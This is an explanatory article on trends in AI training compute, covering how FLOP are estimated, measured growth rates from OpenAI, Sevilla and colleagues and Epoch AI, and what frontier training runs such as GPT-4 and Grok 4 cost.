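# Trends in AI training compute and how much countries and companies can spend on them

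## Training compute and the question of who can pay for it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest models, this number has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. The price of computation has fallen far more slowly, so developers have spent more. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated that the largest AI experiment at the time had cost about $10 million. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) put the computing cost of a leading model at about $500 million and that of a next-generation model at $1 billion to $10 billion. How long this spending can keep growing depends on who pays and how much money they have.

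### What training compute counts

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and rules for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. A language model receives a stretch of text and guesses the next token (a word or part of a word). The training software compares the guess with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The first and most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. The whole process that produces one model is called a training run. Frontier models are the few with the most training compute at the time of their release.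 Running a finished model for users is called inference and does not count towards training compute.

Training a model consists almost entirely of adding and multiplying floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form of scientific notation, as a fixed number of digits and an exponent. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

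The total is easy to approximate for a language model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that training takes six operations per parameter per token: two to produce the prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to calculate the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI. Larger runs may well exist, since developers disclose little about how they build their most advanced models.

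FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip or data centre, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Some authors write FLOPS or FLOPs for either. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At full speed, one H100 would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. Chips in real training runs are much slower, partly because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that made some of the first estimates of the trend, typically assumed a third of the rated speed. At that speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 100,000 H100s about 88 days.

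OpenAI stated its results in petaflop/s-days, which older papers abbreviate as "pfs-day" or "PF-day". One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10¹⁵ × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go in 2017, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, some 300,000 times as much. Grok 4 took about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

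OpenAI chose to track the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because it thought this number was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Data and better algorithms matter too, but they are harder to quantify. The correlation has exceptions, such as the main model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training it took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, which was small even then.

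### Doubling times and orders of magnitude

Training compute grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by roughly the same factor every year instead of rising by the same amount. If a developer's largest run this year uses 1 unit of compute and that figure doubles every six months, its largest run will use 4 units in one year, 16 in two, 64 in three, 256 in four and 1,024 in five. Three-quarters of the five-year increase comes in the last year, and the same would be true of spending if it grew at that rate.

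In this example the doubling time is six months and the yearly growth factor is 4. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold rise is three orders of magnitude, and fourfold growth a year is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. For a yearly growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g, and the orders of magnitude per year are log₁₀ g. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the measured growth for frontier language models since 2020 in all three forms, as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Over five years, compute that doubles every 5.2 months grows about 3,000-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months.

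### Why developers want more of it

Developers pay for more compute because they can predict, within limits, how far it will reduce a model's errors. The usual measure is loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next in text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes and found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided that the developer divided the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. On the same fit, halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Researchers call this kind of regularity a scaling law. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that a developer can fit the curve to many small, cheap runs and forecast the loss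 of a far larger one before committing the compute. Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody could guess every next word of a text, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law with a floor: L = L∞ + A × C^−α. C is compute, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from their runs. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor, so each increase costs more and reduces the loss by less than the one before. The curve is an empirical pattern that is not guaranteed to hold, and its slope can change from one training method to another.

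### Why the bill has to rise

Cheaper computation offsets part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but that the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of chips buys, has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, which is not nearly fast enough to keep spending steady. If compute grows fivefold a year while each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending on the largest run has to grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times a year, which is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5 times for the growth of training costs.

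Large economies usually grow by a few per cent a year, so spending that grows several-fold a year takes up an ever larger share of the economy. That share cannot pass 100 per cent, and in practice the growth would stop much earlier, when investors or taxpayers refused to keep funding it. Carey wrote that the 2018 trend could last much beyond a decade only if economic output started growing tenfold or more each year.

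In 2018, OpenAI acknowledged the same limit but thought it was distant. It expected cost to eventually stop developers from adding more chips to each run, but saw plenty of room for growth because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware of all kinds. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capital expenditure on AI alone, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, was approaching $1 trillion a year. That is roughly the total OpenAI had cited for all computer hardware, although the two figures do not cover quite the same things and prices have risen since 2018.

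Carey argued that how long the growth can last depends on three quantities: how fast the cost of the largest runs is growing, what such a run costs today, and the most that anyone would spend on one. The growth in cost depends on how fast compute is growing and how fast its price is falling. Carey's values gave 3.5 to 10 years from 2018. Researchers can measure the first two quantities, with some error, but the spending ceiling is a judgement about politics and expected profit, and it differs between actors. Carey assumed a ceiling of 1 per cent of a year's national output for the United States government, then about $200 billion, and $20 billion for a technology company, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year.

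### Shares of GDP, flows and stocks

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Dividing a programme's cost by GDP makes spending comparable across decades and countries, because it adjusts for both inflation and the size of the economy. The American space agency NASA spent $4.5 billion in 1966, at the height of the Apollo programme to land people on the Moon. That is a small sum in dollars beside today's AI budgets, but it was 0.55 per cent of American GDP, which was then $815 billion. The same share of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one now, would be $165 billion a year. A share of GDP measures how heavy a burden is, but not whether a particular government or company could raise the money. A company cannot levy taxes, so it has to find customers, lenders or shareholders.

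GDP and capital expenditure are flows, or amounts per period. So is the roughly $60 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A data centre is a stock, an asset held at a given moment, which its owner may have paid for over several years and may use for several more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the leading systems as stocks, each with more than 100,000 AI chips and hardware worth billions of dollars. Comparing the value of a stock with one year's GDP overstates the yearly burden if the owner spread the purchase over several years.

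A training run uses chips for only part of their working life. Suppose a developer buys $4 billion of chips, expects them to last four years and trains one model on them for three months. The run takes up one-sixteenth of the chips' life, so its amortised cost, the share of the purchase price attributed to it, is $250 million. But the developer needed $4 billion before the run could begin. OpenAI drew this distinction in 2018, when it believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy and that the amortised cost was much lower. The purchase price better indicates who can afford to compete, while the amortised cost measures how much of the hardware's value went into one model.

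Comparisons of spending also need to cover matching periods. Carey's figure of 1 per cent for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, comes from a source that divides about three years of spending by the GDP of 1945 alone, while the Apollo figure divides one year's spending by that same year's GDP. Current AI figures are just as easy to mismatch. The $500 million that Bengio and colleagues give is the cost of one training run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts one developer's spending on compute and infrastructure, Anthropic's, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which also covers experiments and serving customers. Even that is small next to the whole industry's yearly capital expenditure, which is about 2,000 times the cost of the run.

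## How fast training compute has grown

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so researchers usually estimate it from other details. Every published growth rate is based on many such estimates, some of which are accurate to within a few tens of per cent, while others could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

### Estimating a model's compute

One method is to count the operations, which can be estimated as six per parameter per token for a dense language model, since it uses all its parameters for every token. The main model in the 2017 transformer paper had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (2.13 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its model database, works through the same network layer by layer and puts the total at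 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The rule gives a higher figure because about 62 million of the parameters are in embedding tables, where the model looks up a list of numbers for each token and does no arithmetic. Leaving them out lowers the estimate to 6.8 × 10¹⁸. In models a thousand times larger, these tables are a small share of the parameters, so leaving them out changes the result little.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those active parameters belong in the formula for training compute. A company may advertise a model with trillions of parameters that needs far less compute than a dense model of that size.

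The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each rated at 1.58 trillion operations per second. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 0.33, which gives 2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting AlexNet's operations directly gives almost the same result, just under 5 × 10¹⁷. The methods agreed less well for a system that trained 12,800 small networks in search of the best design, where counting gave 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 31. OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value.

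Epoch AI prefers counting operations when a developer has published enough detail, because the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed, so the guess can change the estimate by a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI also counts 8-bit and 32-bit operations equally, although an 8-bit operation is less precise and uses fewer hardware resources.

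### The measurements so far

"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covered 15 systems from 2012 to 2017, when training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. It originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). OpenAI's page now gives 3.4 months, or a little over tenfold growth a year. OpenAI compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which people often restate as computing performance doubling every 18 months. At the 18-month rate, compute would have risen only 12-fold over the same period.

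A year later OpenAI added older systems to its data, going back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. Between 1959 and 2012 training compute doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as Moore's law. The booms and busts in AI funding barely showed in the data, although the older estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled a much larger sample of 123 milestone models from 1952 to 2022. They chose models that were highly cited, historically important, in notable use or a clear advance on earlier results. To measure growth, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date; the line's slope gives the exponential growth rate. Compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They also separated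 out a group of unusually large models, mostly from big companies, that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. These used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of their time, but their compute doubled more slowly, about every 10 months.

By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many estimates. Between 2010 and May 2024, compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models and 5.3 a year for models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year, and checked this range against the largest models then known. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 1 × 10²⁵ by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and fivefold gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the same growth rates give 4 to 8 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI's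 estimate was 5 × 10²⁵.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after Epoch AI's sample ended, so the model provides a further check on the trend. Its training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies growth of about 4.3 times a year since GPT-3, or a doubling every 5.7 months. The ten-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues measured for large models, which they had warned might be noise, therefore did not last. Epoch AI projected in 2022 that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶, based on the six-month doubling and an allowance for an eventual slowdown. Grok 4 used about six times the central figure.

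The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dashboard estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. It puts the total rise among the five largest models at about 10,000-fold. Over five years, fourfold yearly growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by about 7,800, so even this fairly narrow interval produces a wide range of projections.

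| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2017 | about 11× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 1952 to 2010 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models except the unusually large ones | 2010 to 2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large models | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
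| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5× | 5.2 months |

### Why the growth rates differ

Training compute grew unusually fast in the years that OpenAI studied. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero from the end of 2017, they found that compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. Growth in the compute used for the largest models then slowed sharply. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model of mid-2020 would have used more than 500 times as much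 as AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero distorts estimates of growth because it used far more training compute than any other model at the time. It learned Go by playing against itself, and most of its compute went into simulating games to produce data. An outlier this large steepens the fitted line if it comes at the end of the period and flattens it if it comes at the start. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the training compute of the ten largest models grew 4.2 times a year after 2018 when AlphaGo Zero and a closely related system, AlphaGo Master, were excluded, and 3.3 times a year when they were included. Epoch AI reasonably left them out because game-playing systems have little in common with the language models that now dominate the frontier.

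There are two explanations for the slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues thought that companies had suddenly become willing to spend much more on a few flagship projects, creating a separate group of very large models. They thought OpenAI had mixed this group with ordinary research models. They were not confident in the distinction, because they had first picked out the large models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold to match. Epoch AI later suggested that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they had to build large dedicated clusters, which took longer. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation either.

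The growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models in general. Language models started small but had caught up with the largest models of any kind by about 2020. After that, compute for the ten largest language models grew by a factor of 5 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.3. A trend that starts in 2017 therefore includes several years of catching up that will not happen again, so the dashboard's starting point of 2020 is a better basis for judging how fast frontier spending has to rise.

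Researchers also define the frontier differently. Sevilla and colleagues used a statistical test of how far a model's compute exceeded that of its contemporaries. Epoch AI's 2024 study instead took the ten largest models at each date, partly because outliers affect this definition less. It found noticeably faster growth than under the old definition, and changing the number of models in the group made little difference. The dashboard uses the five largest language models.

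The estimated growth rate for notable models of all kinds has stayed close to the 2022 result as the data have grown. The September 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts it at 4.4 times a year since 2010. The first forecasts relied on the measurement for 2012 to 2017, which found much faster growth than the other modern measurements.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for the ten largest models at each date since 2018.

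| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The three rates multiply together, so each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For the rate of 1.69, that share is about 40 per cent. After five years at these rates, a developer would be using 14 times as many chips, each 5.6 times as fast, and running them for 8.4 times as long, which would increase training compute about 640-fold.

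Multiplying the yearly rates gives 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group of models. The gap arises because many models lack one or more of the three figures, so each trend is calculated from a slightly different set of models. For models with all three, the combined growth was 4.3 times a year. Better utilisation may also have contributed, but Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models, and the improvement of about 10 per cent a year suggested by those figures was too uncertain to include.

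The number of chips contributes most to the growth in training compute, and its lead over other factors is wider among the largest models. It accounts for 48 per cent of the growth among the five largest. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 much faster chips.

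Growth in training time is the least sustainable of the three. In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that the length of training runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and argued that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic.

Chips become faster partly because developers switch to shorter number formats. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Since Epoch AI counts both kinds of operation equally, a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double its measured compute on the same chips. New chips also cost more, so faster chips don't necessarily make compute cheaper. A chip that is 41 per cent faster and 41 per cent more expensive provides the same compute per dollar. The 27 per cent of growth that came from faster chips is therefore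 not a measure of how much growth required no extra spending. More chips and longer runs account for the remaining 73 per cent, and both use up more hardware for each model.

### How little is known about the newest models

Epoch AI, which grades each record in its database by its likely error, now covers more than 3,500 models. "Confident" records should be accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. GPT-4's record is speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time.

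Estimates of training compute can be very uncertain, as GPT-4.5 shows. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low figures gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the two high figures gives 16.5 million, 4.6 times as many. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, the range widens to nearly eightfold, and it doubles again if the chips could have used either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction. But GPT-4.5 is one of the better-documented closed models, with satellite images of its probable data centre, so estimates for others may be even less certain.

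When even less information is available, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. It inferred compute for several models when it compiled a list of those above 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone studying how compute affects performance has to leave these estimates out, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two. The estimates also become less reliable whenever a new training method raises scores without much extra compute.

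Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New post-training methods then taught models to reason at length before answering, which let a model match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model than GPT-4.5 to produce GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks although it probably took less compute to train. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much compute as the generation before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

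The models trained with the most compute are no longer always the most capable. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4 had, while the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Growth in the largest runs is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a typical leading model needs, and a spending forecast should specify which of the two it tracks.

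It has also become harder to say what belongs in a model's training compute. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's training should count towards the smaller model's compute. Researchers counted the simulated games that produced AlphaGo Zero's data, so there is a case for counting synthetic text too. But one large model may supply data to many smaller ones, and counting all of its training towards each of them would count the same operations many times.

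If every estimate of training compute were three times too high, the measured growth rate would stay the same. Random errors partly cancel out across many models. The growth rate would be wrong, however, if estimates for recent models were consistently too high or too low compared with those for older ones. This is a real risk now that the newest models are the least documented.

In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, about a year after its release. Its successor, Grok 5, was due in the first quarter of 2026 but had not appeared by early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said that his Colossus 2 data centre was training seven models, including one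 with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Converting these parameter counts to FLOP requires the number of training tokens and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters.

If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has computing capacity equal to that of 1.5 million H100s. At a third of their rated 8-bit speed, that many H100s could perform 5 × 10²⁷ operations in about two months if they did nothing else. A company may have carried out a run of this size without disclosing it, or growth in the largest runs may have slowed since mid-2025, but there isn't enough public data to tell which.

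### A single run within a developer's total compute

The final run that produces a released model accounts for only a small part of a developer's computing. Before that run, staff test ideas on smaller models, generate synthetic data and train models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development went to work other than the final runs of released models. It based this on spending figures that OpenAI had shown to investors and on Epoch AI's own estimates for models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

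Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models, and without them it falls to 12.2 per cent.

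These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of operations, because chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or staff are debugging code. Denain and Wu also expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs, because they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, so it is unclear how much latecomers can save by copying.

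OpenAI's total compute has since grown faster than its largest models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's capacity rose 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If every chip could work on a single model at a third of its rated speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken 85 days on the 2023 fleet and 5 days on the 2025 fleet. Over the same period OpenAI moved from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which probably needed less training compute. About half of the company's compute went to inference in 2025, a larger share than the year before, and the rest had to cover both experiments and final runs. No published breakdown of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025 is as detailed as the one for 2024, but a final run of GPT-5's size would have used a smaller share of a much larger total.

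## What a training run costs

To estimate what a training run costs, Denain and Wu divide the model's training operations by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by the price of each. An H100 running at a third of its rated 8-bit speed performs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 210 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $420 million.

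Both the chip's real speed and the hourly price are uncertain. For two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training reached 15 to 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed and that a chip-hour cost $1.50 to $3.00. For the same number of operations, the most expensive combination costs 4.7 times as much as the cheapest. The price also depends on what it covers. A rental fee includes the cloud company's profit, while a developer that owns its chips pays for them up front. In both cases, researchers' salaries and failed experiments are additional costs.

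### The cost of GPT-4, measured five ways

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared several measures of cost. They studied 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that had ranked among the ten largest by training compute. They also collected 142 historical prices for buying or renting chips.

Their preferred measure was the amortised cost of the chips, servers and networking, plus electricity. Instead of assuming a fixed working life, they reasoned that hardware loses value because newer chips offer more computation for the same money. They estimated that price-performance was rising by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38 per cent, a year. Hardware therefore kept 10^−0.14, or 72 per cent, of its value after a year. The cost of a run is the value that the hardware loses during it:

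amortised hardware cost ≈ V × (H ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

V is the value of one chip when training starts, including its share of the servers and networking. H is the total chip-hours, and 8,760 is the hours in a year. The last two factors multiply to 0.32, so the formula slightly overstates the loss over a full year (32 per cent instead of 28), but it is accurate enough for runs of a few months. Suppose a developer buys a $1 billion cluster and, a year later, trains a model on it for 90 days. The cluster is worth $724 million when the run starts and loses about 8 per cent of that, or $58 million, by the end.

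GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million by this method. On average across the frontier models, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the amortised cost, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, networking between servers 17 per cent and electricity 9 per cent.

Cottier and colleagues also multiplied chip-hours by cloud companies' listed rental prices, usually for a three-year commitment. The results were about twice the amortised estimates on average, which suggests roughly $80 million for GPT-4. The researchers expected rental prices to overstate the cost of frontier models, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. But for OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, the rental-price estimate of $1.5 million was closer to the developer's own record than the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. Meta's engineers logged 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98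 million.

Neither method covers the work that comes before the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning raise a model's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Including this extra compute brought GPT-4's amortised hardware cost to $90 million. They also added the pay of research staff, including company shares, for four models. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total and hardware for 47 to 64 per cent. If hardware's share for GPT-4 fell within that range, the model's full development cost was about $140 million to $190 million. The staff costs are rough because they are based on the number of people credited on each model (284 for GPT-4) and a guess at how much of their time each person gave.

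Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost far more than any of these, about $800 million.

| What the figure covers | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and electricity, final run | $40 million |
| Cloud rental, final run | about $80 million |
| Amortised hardware, whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development, including staff | about $140 million to $190 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

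The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, and even the highest leaves out the data centre building.

### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs estimated from rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. A model's true amortised cost could be between a third of the estimate and four times the estimate, and the uncertainty is greater for models trained on Google's own chips (TPUs). Google did not sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to infer what they cost to make. Among models not trained on TPUs, costs grew about 3 times a year.

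Costs have risen faster in recent years. Epoch AI put the growth at 3.5 times a year in November 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, explains that this rate is measured from 2020 and also covers amortised hardware and energy for the final run. The most expensive models give a slightly lower figure. In Epoch AI's table of training costs, GPT-3 cost $2 million in 2020 and Grok 4 cost $500 million in July 2025, both in 2023 dollars. That is a 250-fold rise in just over five years, or about 3 times a year.

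In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected, extrapolating from GPT-4, that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Their trend implied a cost of about $300 million in July 2025, well below the cost of Grok 4.

### How fast computation has become cheaper

Carey's 2018 analysis used rates of improvement in price-performance of tenfold every 4 years (78 per cent a year) and tenfold every 12 years (21 per cent a year). Epoch AI measured a rate of 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, which is about midway between Carey's two rates and would bring a tenfold improvement in 5.8 years.

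Epoch AI calculated this rate by dividing the combined speed of AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It also multiplied each chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers the chip processes, so doubling speed by halving that length doesn't count as an improvement. Training compute in FLOP isn't adjusted this way, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can get more FLOP per dollar than the 49 per cent rate would give.

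The improvement has come in steps. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, when buyers spent most of their money on H100s and closely related chips. Buyers then switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91 per cent more speed per dollar than those bought in 2024. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast. That makes it 37 times as fast per dollar, which also works out to about 49 per cent a year over nine years.

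Some developers pay much less than others for the same computation. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This overstates Google's advantage, because Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. Gemini Ultra, which Google trained on TPUs, used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, yet its estimated amortised cost was only $30 million.

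Price-performance growth of 49 per cent a year almost exactly accounts for the gap between fivefold annual growth in compute and 3.5-fold annual growth in cost. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assumed price-performance growth of 40 per cent and calculated that spending grew 3.57-fold a year. The close match is partly luck, because Epoch AI's confidence intervals are fourfold to sixfold a year for compute and 36 to 66 per cent for price-performance, so the implied growth in cost could be anywhere from 2.4-fold to 4.4-fold a year. The price data also start three years later than the compute data. Comparing individual models is a more direct check. GPT-3 got about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar of amortised cost and Grok 4 got about 10¹⁸, an improvement of roughly 45 per cent a year.

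Cheaper chips also reduce the cost of replicating an older model. If compute per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, the compute that cost $40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 would cost about $12 million three years later. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports a larger fall in the cost of replicating a model, from tens of millions of dollars in 2023 to single-digit millions in 2026. Better training methods would have to account for the rest of that fall.

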